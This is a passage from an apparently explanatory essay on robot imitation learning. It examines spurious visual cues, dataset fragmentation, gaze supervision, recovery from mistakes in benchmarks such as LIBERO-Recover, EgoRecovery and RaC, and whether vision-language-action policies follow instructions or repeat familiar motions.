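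The second task was to cut a tube that already had three clips on it. The team recorded 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder and took 700 video clips from Hansen and colleagues' recordings of pig gallbladders, again estimating the movements. They tested the policies on the artificial gallbladder, on normal pig gallbladders, and on abnormal ones in which the duct and artery had switched places or still had tissue around them. The table again gives successes out of 20 trials, in that order.

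| Training data | ACT | $\pi_0$ | GR00T-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 demonstrations on the artificial gallbladder | 16, 3, 3 | 10, 0, 2 | 16, 4, 5 |
| The same demonstrations and 700 videos | 17, 14, 10 | 13, 7, 4 | 14, 11, 10 |

On abnormal anatomy, ACT improved from 3 successes to 10 and GR00T-H from 5 to 10. This is encouraging for the broad-data view because the videos showed the duct on its usual side. But both policies still failed half the time, and the clips already marked the tube to cut, so the robots didn't have to tell the tubes apart. The team also didn't train a policy on 1,400 artificial demonstrations, so part of the gain could come from having more examples.

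Neither experiment shows which cues the first policies used. The policies may have relied on the color of the pad, or they may have failed to recognize a needle on wet tissue. Changes in appearance aren't always a problem, since the gallbladder robot still worked after Kim and colleagues dyed the tissue red.

### Large datasets made of separate parts

Companies that train VLAs hope to avoid spurious cues by using far more data. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, contains over a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025), three policies trained on this collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently reached for a can of Coke instead, which was a task from another laboratory's part of the collection.

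Xing and colleagues attribute this to fragmentation. Each laboratory records a few tasks in a few settings, and the settings rarely overlap, so the background or camera angle can reveal which task is likely. They describe the problem with two quantities, $u$ for what matters to the task (such as the object and the instruction) and $v$ for what doesn't (such as the viewpoint). If a dataset has two equally large parts that share no values of $u$ or $v$, and the two vary independently within each part, their normalized mutual information is

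$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}.$$

$I(u,v)$ measures how much the viewpoint reveals about the task, $H$ is entropy, a measure of variety in bits, and $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within each part. With one task and one viewpoint per part, $C = 0$ and $\bar{I} = 1$, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each part, $C = 8$ and $\bar{I}$ falls to one third, but the viewpoint still rules out half of the tasks, as before. More variety within each part makes the shortcut less useful relative to everything else the policy must learn. Only overlap between the parts can remove the shortcut.

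The team confirmed on a real robot that overlap helps. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on one task filmed from one viewpoint and a second task filmed from another, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped. The policy succeeded only 20 percent of the time and often performed the task it had learned from that viewpoint instead. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, the policy stopped confusing the tasks and succeeded 75 percent of the time. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success from 20 to 55 percent without new demonstrations.

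Added variety can also make things worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations dropped to zero. Some overlap may not be enough if the proportions are uneven. In the bookshelf data, the white background appeared with both pulls, but three times as often with the horizontal one.

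### Recording where the expert looks

An expert's eye movements offer some evidence about which features matter. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used an eye tracker to record people during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They then trained policies with the objective

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{gaze}}.$$

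The first term is the usual error in predicting actions. The second is the squared difference between a map of where the person looked and a map of where the network's image-processing layers are most active. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker after training.

On average, the gaze term raised Atari scores by 13.0 percent over plain behavior cloning, and by 27.1 percent in versions of the games that displayed the player's previous action. Driving scores rose by 8.2 percent on familiar routes and 8.5 percent on new ones. The larger gain in the altered games suggests that gaze counteracts spurious cues, but it doesn't eliminate their effect. In Demon Attack, displaying the previous action lowered the score of plain cloning from 734 to 263, and the gaze term raised it only to 437.

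These tests involved no robot arms. Gaze also shows only where a surgeon looked, not what the surgeon was checking, such as the width of the duct or the position of a clip. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method doesn't address policies that copy past actions. The method would still be worth trying on tissue, especially since the gallbladder operators already wear a headset that could hold an eye tracker.

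Marking the target while the robot works is riskier, because the policy can come to depend on the mark. In *ResCue* (2026), a policy that receives an outline of the target object succeeded 56.5 percent of the time with the correct outline, 46.9 percent with none and 24.6 percent with the outline of a different object. Chavan and colleagues found a similar dependence in a VLA that sorted medical instruments by their visible state. It chose the right destination in all ten trials with the highlight it had seen in training, but in only five without it.

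### Whether varied data is enough

Supporters of the broad-data view can reply that all these failures come from gaps in the training data. On this view, the policy relied on the background, the viewpoint or the pad because the engineers never varied it enough, and better data would fix the problem.

When Chavan and colleagues pasted artificial look-alikes into the training images, ACT's success rate in cluttered scenes rose from 39.5 to 100 percent in the first task and from 14 to 64 percent in the second, with no new demonstrations. Even after learning to ignore clutter, the policy still failed in some trials, mostly because it couldn't locate the container when the container's position varied.

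Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, show that the kind of variety in training affects how well a robot performs when irrelevant objects are removed. Their simulated robot passes a red cube from one arm to the other. When six irrelevant cubes lay in the same places throughout training, ACT succeeded 89 percent of the time with those cubes present but 23 percent without them, even though an emptier table should make the task easier. Varying the cubes' color and position during training, but always keeping six, raised success without them to only 34 percent. Varying their number evenly from one to six as well raised it to 91 percent.

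The same team reached 82 percent with the original recordings by adapting the masking method from the brake-light work. That method requires trial runs with a reward instead of varied demonstrations.

The coverage reply is strongest when engineers know which feature to vary. It is weaker as a general defense, because almost any failure looks like a gap in coverage in hindsight. The people who recorded six cubes had no obvious reason to suspect that the robot needed them. Some cues are also hard to separate from the action by recording more data of the same kind. In the brake-light calculation, only two images in 100 distinguish the light from the real reason for braking, and another thousand hours of ordinary driving would not change that proportion.

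Nobody has shown whether varying the features engineers think of also protects a policy against the ones they overlook. To test this, a team could record clip placements on pig tissue with several irrelevant features, such as the tint of the light, the camera angle and the color of the surrounding cloth, each linked to one of the two tubes. The team would break some of these links in the training data, then reverse the remaining ones during testing. If policies trained with more of the links broken also relied less on the remaining cues, broad data would protect against cues nobody anticipated. If they relied on the remaining cues as much as before, engineers would have to discover each cue from the robot's failures.

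## Whether the robot can recover after a mistake

Even a robot trained on varied demonstrations will sometimes miss a grasp or knock something over. To recover, it has to complete the original task from a situation that its own mistake created. An ordinary success rate reveals little about this ability. If a policy makes a mistake in a fraction $f$ of its runs and recovers from a fraction $r$ of those mistakes, its success rate is

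$$1 - f(1-r).$$

A policy that makes a mistake in 3 percent of runs and never recovers has the same 97 percent success rate as a policy that makes a mistake in 30 percent of runs and recovers nine times out of ten.

### Starting from a failure

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, measured recovery separately. They ran six policies on 130 tasks from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated household tasks, and saved runs that went wrong. A vision-language model estimated when each run had failed. The team then restored the simulator to the failed state and had a policy try to finish the task from there. This produced 2,178 scenarios at four levels of difficulty:

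- **Level 1:** the robot only has to repeat the failed action, such as a missed grasp of an object that hasn't moved.
- **Level 2:** the object has shifted or fallen over, and the robot has to handle it differently.
- **Level 3:** the robot has to put the object back into a usable state before it can continue.
- **Level 4:** the mistake disturbed something outside the original task, such as a bowl that now blocks the way to a bottle, and the robot has to clear it away first.

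The table shows the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that the team rebuilt on a newer vision-language model. LIBERO-100 is the largest of the four suites and includes the longest tasks.

| Suite | Normal start | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 40.8 | 12.1 | 12.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Object | 98.4 | 56.4 | 41.9 | 25.1 | 7.9 | 32.6 |
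| Goal | 97.9 | 56.9 | 30.8 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 24.6 |
| LIBERO-100 | 94.5 | 39.4 | 20.6 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 19.3 |

All six policies tested scored zero at level 4 of LIBERO-100. Failures at the higher levels were less common, so these zeros come from fewer scenarios than the other results. The published figures may also contain an error, because OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ have exactly the same nonzero score in six of the 16 combinations of suite and level, and two different policies would rarely match that often. Small differences between policies therefore deserve little weight.

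Part of the drop from 97.6 to 15.6 percent comes from the choice of scenarios. Averaged over the policies, success on the Spatial suite was only 15.0 percent in the phase before the failure and 6.7 percent after it, so many of the scenarios were already difficult for the policies before the mistake. Half of the test runs also began with the gripper closed, which is unusual in LIBERO. But in the other suites, the mistakes themselves greatly reduced success. On LIBERO-100, average success fell from 26.2 percent before the failure to 0.3 percent after it.

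In some failed runs, the policy seemed not to detect its mistake. In one, the robot missed a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged. In others, the policy seemed to lack a suitable response. The robot approached a fallen juice container as if it were still upright, or kept bumping into a bowl while reaching for the bottle behind it.

Two of the six policies use models trained to predict video, which might help them foresee the results of their actions. These two did badly on nearly all the tasks, which is mostly why their performance was more even than that of the others. They had the two lowest scores at level 1 in three of the four suites. A robot evidently needs more than a predictive model to recover, although these two policies weren't set up to plan with their predictions.

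Recovery also declined in every suite as Liu and colleagues increased the number of actions the robot executed per observation from 4 to 32, or from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds of movement. In ordinary runs, longer chunks of actions often help because they carry the robot through pauses and prevent it from reacting badly to its own small errors. But after a missed grasp, a long chunk carries the empty gripper to the plate. A robot might do best with long chunks while the task is going well and short ones after a mistake, but it would first have to notice the mistake.

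### Recording recoveries in advance

Ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1 percent of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and found that the operator brought the robot back to an earlier, workable position in 3.68 percent of those episodes. A team relying on ordinary data would need a great many recordings to collect enough recoveries from any one kind of mistake.

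The gallbladder robot SRT-H's developers staged the mistakes instead. According to Hansen and colleagues, the recordings include staged recoveries for all grasping, clipping and cutting tasks. These are nine of the 17 tasks, and the other eight only return the instrument to its home position. The recordings contain about 5,155 recoveries, an average of roughly 570 for each of the nine tasks.

A flag switches the lower policy from task instructions to corrections. Because Kim and colleagues kept the recoveries in separate folders, they could set the flag to "true" for every recovery and "false" for every ordinary demonstration in training without extra labeling work. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, the upper policy predicts the flag and both instructions every three seconds from the five most recent endoscope images, and chooses the correction from 18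 kinds of movement. The lower policy then predicts about two seconds of movement. The robot executes the first 30 time steps when grasping and the first 20 when clipping or cutting, which is a second or less at the recording rate.

During the eight successful procedures, people loaded the clips and changed the instruments, but nobody corrected the robot's movements. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, or roughly 48 times in total. If most of these corrections were necessary, a robot that couldn't recover from mistakes would almost certainly have failed in some of the procedures. But a robot that recovered from only 94 percent of its mistakes would still have about a one in twenty chance of correcting all 48, even though it would fail in about three procedures out of ten.

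The upper policy predicted the right task instruction 97 percent of the time, the right flag 95 percent of the time and the right correction only 70 percent of the time. The robot can still succeed after a wrong correction because it gets another chance three seconds later. If the predictions were independent, at least one of three corrections would be right 97 percent of the time. Retrying works as long as a wrong correction does no harm, as when the clip applier moves slightly the wrong way in open space, but it would not work if the scissors were around a tube.

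Compared with one expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41 percent longer. Krieger told Science Friday that the team ran it slowly so people could intervene, and described the corrections as responses to "small, little displacements". The mistakes in the project's videos, such as overshooting a tube or missing a grasp, belong at level 1 or 2 of LIBERO-Recover, because the robot can fix them by moving the instrument and trying again. The gallbladder results therefore don't show how the robot would handle a clip that had locked in the wrong place.

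Kim and colleagues also tested four versions of the system, which lacked the corrective instructions, the instrument cameras, the later fine-tuning of the upper policy or the division into two levels. They conclude that the two-level design improves recovery. None of these versions was trained on ordinary demonstrations in place of the same number of recovery demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much the recovery demonstrations contributed.

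*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides that kind of evidence for four simpler tasks: inserting a brush into a cup, sweeping a table, placing a disk and stacking cubes. The team compared policies trained on different mixtures of robot demonstrations and recordings of people doing the tasks with their own hands. They tested each policy on each task 20 times from a normal start and 20 from a faulty one. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the four tasks.

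| Training data | Normal start | Faulty start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary robot demonstrations | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus 300 ordinary human recordings | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| The same 50, plus 300 human recoveries | 42.5 | 8.8 |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries | 56.3 | 52.5 |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries and 300 ordinary human recordings | 63.8 | 65.0 |
| The same 50, plus 50 robot recoveries and 300 human recoveries | 71.2 | 71.2 |
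| The last mixture, with the EgoRecovery method | 80.0 | 85.0 |

Fifty robot recoveries raised the success rate after a faulty start from 0 to 52.5 percent, whereas 300 ordinary human recordings, which contained no recoveries, left it at zero. This is strong evidence for recording recoveries, but 50 robot demonstrations are too few to test Tedrake's suggestion that recovery emerges from scale. The faults tested were also of the same kind as those in the training recoveries, though the starting positions weren't exactly the same.

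People can record recoveries far faster with their own hands than by steering a robot. Ge and colleagues collected about 517 recoveries per hour by hand and 49 on the robot. The human recordings helped only when combined with robot recoveries, because hands and grippers touch objects differently. The robot succeeded from 75 percent of faulty starts when trained with 20 robot recoveries and 600 human ones, and from 85 percent with 50 robot recoveries and 300 human ones.

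This method would be hard to use in surgery, because nobody can reach through a keyhole incision and correct a clip by hand the way a person can restack cubes in seconds. Video of surgeons recovering from their own slips might serve instead, if enough of it exists.

### Corrections on the robot's own mistakes

With DAgger, no one has to guess which mistakes to stage, because the expert supplies the right actions for situations the robot itself has reached. In early rounds, the expert may still control a share $\beta$ of the steps. Software such as the library described in RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies* lets engineers set how quickly $\beta$ falls. If it starts at 1 and halves each round, the expert controls half of the steps in the second round and about 3 percent in the sixth, when the robot produces nearly all of the situations itself.

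The error bound for this method follows from comparing a series of imaginary runs. In run $t$, the robot controls the first $t$ steps and the expert does the rest. Run 0 belongs entirely to the expert and run $T$ entirely to the robot, and each run differs from the one before it only in who takes step $t$. Adding up the differences gives the total loss:

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \hat\pi}\left[V^\star_t(s_t) - Q^\star_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\right] \le \mu T \epsilon.$$

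Here $V^\star_t(s_t)$ is the reward still to come if the expert acts from state $s_t$ onward. $Q^\star_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))$ is the reward if the robot takes one action and the expert then takes over. The difference is zero when the robot's action matches the expert's and at most $\mu$ when it doesn't. The states $s_t \sim \hat\pi$ are those produced by the robot's own behavior, and $\epsilon$ is its average error rate in them.

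In the earlier example of 500 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 5 steps if each mistake sets the robot back at most ten steps. If one mistake can spoil the rest of the run, the bound is no better than the quadratic one for plain copying. The repeated rounds of training are meant to make $\epsilon$ small in the states the robot itself reaches, where ordinary demonstrations don't control it. This works only if the policy can match the expert. When Zeng and colleagues' demonstrator acted on habits that the policy couldn't observe, the robot kept hesitating as before despite the corrections.

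DAgger is demanding for a human expert. A surgeon would have to supply the right hand movement for every instant of a run that someone else was controlling, without seeing the effect of any answer. Nobody would stop the robot from completing its mistakes, either. In the human-gated version, HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes control when it gets into trouble, and the engineers add the person's actions to the data. This is easier and safer, but the added data cover only the states in which the person chose to step in. The bound no longer follows directly, because nobody corrects the small errors that the person lets pass.

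*SurgeCount* (2026) applies the idea to a two-armed surgical robot that counts sponges. The engineers run the current policy until it starts to fail, and an operator then steers the robot back to a position where it can continue. The engineers discard the failing actions and keep only the correction. This addresses the concern of the REAL-I Challenge's winning team, which threw out recordings with recoveries because they contained so many mistakes.

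### Going back before going forward

Hu and colleagues found that people who take over from a robot mostly finish the job from the awkward position it is in. They argue that the robot learns more when the person first returns it to a familiar position. In their method, RaC, the operator brings the robot back to a state like those in the original demonstrations, then completes the current subtask. The run ends there, so that the team doesn't spend effort on later subtasks that the robot would normally reach in a different way.

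Their reasoning is that going back is usually easier than going forward. A shirt can lie on a table in many acceptable positions, but the hanger has to enter the collar in just the right way. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failed attempt the robot gets back to a good starting position with probability $q$. With unlimited time, its overall chance of success $S$ satisfies $S = p + (1-p)qS$, so

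$$S = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)q}.$$

If half of all attempts succeed and the robot never recovers from a failed one, $S$, the chance of completing the subtask, is 50 percent. If it recovers from 90 percent of failures and tries again, $S$ is 91 percent. Over five such subtasks, this raises the chance of finishing them all from 3 to 62 percent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

The calculation treats the attempts as independent, but a policy that missed because it relied on the wrong visual cue may miss the same way every time. Irreversible mistakes matter so much because extra attempts cannot correct them. After the robot cuts through the wrong tube, $q$ is zero.

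Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real tasks for a two-armed robot: hanging a shirt, sealing a container and packing a takeout box. With five hours of data, the robot hung the shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0 percent with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations, but on a different robot in a different laboratory. On Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations to reach the same performance on the shirt task. It also consistently did better than HG-DAgger. The training objective was plain behavior cloning throughout, so the improvement came from the choice of recordings.

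Successive versions of the policy made more recoveries in their successful runs, and their success rates rose roughly in step. Hu and colleagues compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the later versions had also trained on more data, which could have raised both figures. To isolate the effect of recovery, the team would need to prevent a fixed policy from retrying and measure how much its success rate fell.

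A robot can also recover too often. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), policies trained on corrections that came after a mistake made 214 unnecessary recoveries in 120 successful runs, while policies trained on corrections that came before the mistake made 21. The first group had apparently learned to back away and start again even when nothing was wrong. This wastes time when a robot is picking up a banana, which was one of the tasks. In surgery, every unnecessary movement near a blood vessel also adds some risk.

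### Noticing that something is wrong

A robot that can correct a misplaced gripper still has to do so at the right time. Behavior cloning handles this implicitly, since the same network has to detect the fault and produce the response. SRT-H and EgoRecovery both train a separate output to detect the fault.

In EgoRecovery, this output is a gate. The network also predicts four numbers, $c$, which describe how much corrective movement remains over the next moments but leave out its direction. These numbers mean the same thing for a human hand and a gripper, so the network can learn them from both. The gate then determines how strongly they affect the robot's action:

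$$\tilde{H} = H + \alpha\left(H \odot \Gamma(c) + B(c)\right),$$

where $H$ is the internal signal that would normally determine the action, $\Gamma$ and $B$ are learned functions that rescale and shift it, $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one, and $\alpha$ is the predicted probability that the robot needs to recover. When $\alpha$ is near zero, the robot behaves as it would without the correction. When Ge and colleagues left the gate fully open all the time, success fell from 80 to 70 percent from a normal start and from 85 to 70 percent from a faulty one.

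*CARE* (2026) measures the benefit of recovery data separately from that of a system that carries out corrections during a run. The table gives average success rates for two VLAs.

| | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.6 | 11.8 |
| Recovery data only | 40.8 | 20.8 |
| Corrections during the run only | 35.8 | 13.8 |
| Both | 54.8 | 31.6 |

For $\pi_0$, the data alone added 9.2 points and the corrections alone added 4.2, but together they added 23.2. The combination probably works better because the policy learns from the data how to carry out a correction, while the added system determines when to use it. A team that only adds recoveries to the training data may therefore benefit much less from those recordings than it could.

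The recovery data in CARE are synthetic. Software displaces the robot from its normal course and generates a movement that corrects the displacement. With the same number of examples, displacements chosen to resemble errors that occur in practice worked better than displacements chosen uniformly from the same range. Covering many small faults this way takes less work than staging each one by hand. The method suits misplaced grippers better than torn tissue, because the software can generate a correction only if the correct response is already known.

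A person can also provide the correction. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), someone watches a video of a failed run and writes a short instruction with a direction, a size and a time. For a robot putting a mug in a microwave, the correction was "forward a little, down a little, 2.6–2.8 s". The robot then tried again from the same starting state, applying the correction for those 0.2 seconds and following its unchanged policy the rest of the time. Most tasks the team corrected this way succeeded with the first version of the correction.

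These policies evidently had most of the skill they needed and failed because they lacked a small correction. This fits the design of SRT-H, which also relies on brief movements described in words. But the person who wrote the microwave correction had already seen the run fail and knew exactly when to intervene. A surgeon supervising a robot would have to recognize the problem as it developed, perhaps after watching many uneventful operations.

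### Practice with a reward

Practice with rewards can teach a robot recoveries that nobody demonstrated, because it can try several responses and keep those that work. However, it is hard to tell which actions led to the result. The espresso robot's bad grip on the portafilter, for example, caused trouble only later.

For $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, Physical Intelligence's second model, which tracks the robot's progress, estimates a value $V(o_t)$ from the current observation. Each remaining step counts as −1, and a failed run incurs a large additional penalty. The credit for the next $n$ steps is

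$$A_t = V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t) - n.$$

Suppose the value is −300 before the robot picks up the portafilter. If it is −240 after 50 steps, the robot has made 60 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so the credit is +10. If a bad grip instead lowers the value to −500, the credit is −250, even though the run won't fail until much later. The company trains the policy with labels that mark actions as better or worse based on this credit, then has it produce actions of the better kind.

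According to Physical Intelligence, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. These figures support the practice view's claim that experience improves reliability. But they don't distinguish a lower error rate $f$ from a higher recovery rate $r$, so the robot may have improved mainly by gripping the portafilter correctly on the first try.

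The value also combines the risk of failure with the time required. If a failure counts as 1,000 steps, a shortcut that saves 20 steps but adds a 1 percent risk of failure looks like an improvement, because the added risk counts as only 10 steps. That may be a sensible trade-off for making espresso. For a surgical robot, engineers would have to set the penalty for a torn duct far higher or forbid risky shortcuts.

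### Why recovery data helped so little in LIBERO-Recover

Liu and colleagues also tried to improve recovery with demonstrations. Four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failure scenarios, about 8.7 hours in all, and the team mixed these with the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The benefit was much smaller than in the work on SRT-H, RaC or EgoRecovery. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded after a failure, in scenarios the team hadn't used for the recordings.

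| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.6 | 32.6 | 24.6 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with recovery data | 17.8 | 33.3 | 27.0 | 23.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 5.7 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 13.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 with recovery data | 11.6 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 20.6 |

The recovery data doubled GR00T's success on the Spatial suite and raised it by about half on LIBERO-100, but had almost no effect on the other two suites. Averaged over the suites, success from a normal start barely changed, rising from 86.5 to 87.2 percent for GR00T and falling from 97.1 to 96.6 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. Liu and colleagues conclude that what the policies learned about recovery doesn't transfer to mistakes they make during ordinary runs.

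The formula at the start of this discussion suggests a simpler explanation for the results from normal starts. The improvement in recovery may have transferred fully but been too small to matter much. GR00T's recovery rate averaged 17.8 percent before the extra training, so its success rate of 86.5 percent implies that it made a mistake in about 16.4 percent of runs. Raising the recovery rate to 21.2 percent should then raise the success rate to 87.1 percent, almost exactly what the team measured. For OpenVLA-OFT, the expected gain is less than a tenth of a point, which is too small for a test of this size to detect.

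EgoRecovery offers a better test, because its policies failed often enough from a normal start for recovery to make a visible difference. With only ordinary robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 37.5 percent of runs and never recovered from a staged fault, which implies that it made a mistake in the other 62.5 percent. After training on robot recoveries, it recovered from 52.5 percent of staged faults. If it had recovered equally well from its own mistakes, it should have succeeded in about 70 percent of runs, but it succeeded in 56.3 percent. This suggests that Liu and colleagues may be right about the problem, even though their own figures don't demonstrate it. A robot's own mistakes may be harder for it to correct than the ones people stage. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

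None of this explains why the recovery rate itself rose so little in LIBERO-Recover. One likely reason is that the data contained few recoveries for each task. The 3,184 recoveries covered 110 kinds of task, or about 29 for each, whereas the gallbladder recordings have roughly 570 for each task that includes recoveries. Another is that training was short. It used about 800,000 examples from a mixture of nearly 1.6 million, so the policy would have been trained on only about half of the recovery data.

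The number of recoveries can't be the whole explanation, because just 50 robot recoveries produced a large improvement in EgoRecovery, where the test faults closely resembled those in training. The mistakes in LIBERO-Recover ranged from a missed grasp to a blocked path, and 29 recordings can't cover many combinations of object, position and fault. SRT-H had the advantage of both many recoveries and a narrow range of mistakes. RaC focused its data on one task at a time and collected them where the robot actually failed.

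The choice of test scenarios may also have hidden some of the benefit. Liu and colleagues collected more failures by running policies already trained on recovery data, and they included some of these failures in the test. Mistakes that those policies had learned to correct would not have ended in failure, so they were less likely to appear in the test.

The policies in LIBERO-Recover also had no separate output for recognizing a fault. CARE's results suggest this could explain much of the difference. Giving OpenVLA-OFT images from earlier in the run raised its average recovery rate from 23.0 to 26.8 percent, slightly more than the 25.4 percent it reached with recovery data. Earlier images make it easier to see what has changed, such as the position of the bowl. But GR00T gained only about one percentage point from them, so a lack of context isn't the main problem for every policy.

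The evidence so far supports a limited version of the broad-data view. Demonstrations can teach a robot to recover from small, reversible mistakes if the recordings cover those mistakes densely and the system recognizes when to use the recoveries. The practice view is stronger on where to find the right mistakes, because the robot's own runs reveal faults that its designers wouldn't have thought to stage. No method described here reliably recovers from mistakes that require the robot to restore or rearrange the scene first.

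An experiment on artificial gallbladders could separate the remaining explanations, because engineers can set up the same fault repeatedly. They would train three policies on equal hours of operator time: one on staged recoveries, one on corrections of its own mistakes, and one on more ordinary demonstrations. Each policy would then start from faults that all three had produced, and in half of the trials a person would signal that something had gone wrong. If the signal removed most of the failures, the robots could recover but could not detect when they needed to. If failures persisted despite the signal, and only the policy trained on its own mistakes did well on unstaged faults, engineers would have to let a robot make mistakes and then train it on the corrections.

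## Whether the robot pursues the goal or repeats the motion

The LIBERO-Recover robot that continued to the plate with an empty gripper seems to have repeated a motion instead of pursuing a goal, but it may have failed to detect its mistake. A better test changes what success requires while keeping the scene familiar. An experimenter can ask for a different object, or keep the task the same and move the object or make it heavier. The usual motion then no longer works, so a robot pursuing the goal should do something different.

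### Why ordinary success rates can't separate the two

A policy can score well without using its instructions if the scene always makes the task obvious. Let $m$ be the probability that the robot completes whichever task it attempts, and let $p$ be the probability that it attempts the instructed task when the scene suggests another. In an ordinary test, where the scene suggests the instructed task, the robot's success rate is $m$, whatever $p$ is. If the experimenter changes the instruction to a task the scene doesn't suggest, the success rate becomes $pm$, assuming the new task is no harder. With $m = 0.95$ and $p = 0$, the robot scores 95 percent in the ordinary test and zero in the changed one.

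Many published scores come from the LIBERO tasks, which test robots only in conditions close to those they were trained in. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks repeat the instructions, objects, surroundings and success conditions of the training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and only slightly.

### Asking for a different object

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, for example, fell from 97.1 to 81.5 percent. To check whether the policies had understood the new wording, the team left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite that tests different objects, and considerably worse only on the suite with long tasks.

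The team then changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and changed the success condition to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object. A lack of skill could explain the failure to pick up the new object, but going for the original one shows that the policy had tied the motion to the scene.

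Zhou and colleagues observed similar behavior in OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$. When the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket. When a can of soup stood in the dressing's place, it picked up the soup. When the researchers removed the bottle, it closed its gripper on air where the bottle usually stood. These runs are illustrative and don't measure how often this happens. Removing the bottle is also an unfair test of whether the robot is copying, since no demonstration showed what to do without one. Still, a robot pursuing the goal would at least have a reason to look elsewhere or stop.

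The policies couldn't reliably combine skills either. One could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when a single instruction included both tasks.

### When a misleading cue competes with the instruction

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, measured how often a visual cue overrides the instruction. Like Xing and colleagues, they gave each of two training tasks its own viewpoint and swapped the viewpoints in the test. Both simulated tasks involved picking up a bowl, but from different places. They counted the cue as overriding the instruction if the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl position.

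The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs. The last two columns show results after a training change the team calls task scrubbing. SmolVLA is a small VLA, and SmolVLA-V1 is a variant built on an older vision-language model.

| Policy | Success, usual pairs | Success, swapped | Cue wins | Success, swapped, after scrubbing | Cue wins after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
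| SmolVLA-V1 | 37 | 4 | 45 | 64 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$ | 70 | 0 | 99 | 48 | 0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 66 | 0 | 100 | 28 | 28 |

The instruction had almost no effect on which bowl $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ reached for. SmolVLA never followed the cue but still failed 90 percent of the time, perhaps because it reached for the right bowl and missed it from the unfamiliar viewpoint. Judged by its low success rate alone, SmolVLA would have seemed almost as unresponsive to instructions as $\pi_0$.

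All these policies learned from the same demonstrations, so gaps in the data can't fully explain such shortcuts. The underlying vision-language model also matters, but stronger performance on general benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. A SmolVLA variant built on Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest tested model on those benchmarks, still often followed the cue.

Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the network's visual signals. Training improves the classifier while adjusting the visual signals to make its predictions worse. Because these signals keep shifting, the instruction becomes a more reliable indicator of the task than they are. Gerigk and colleagues set the strength of this effect separately for each policy, partly based on success on swapped pairs, so the table probably overstates how well the method works. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the method failed in one of three training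 runs and lowered success on the usual pairs from 66 to 45 percent.

They also tested scrubbing on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, purple cups always went left, with a blue towel in the background, and green cups always went right, without the towel. With the pairs swapped, SmolVLA-V1 followed these visual cues instead of the instruction in all 40 trials. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction and succeeded in all 40. The demonstrations were the same both times, so they contained enough information to connect the words with the right movements, but ordinary training hadn't made the policy use it.

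### Keeping the goal and moving the object

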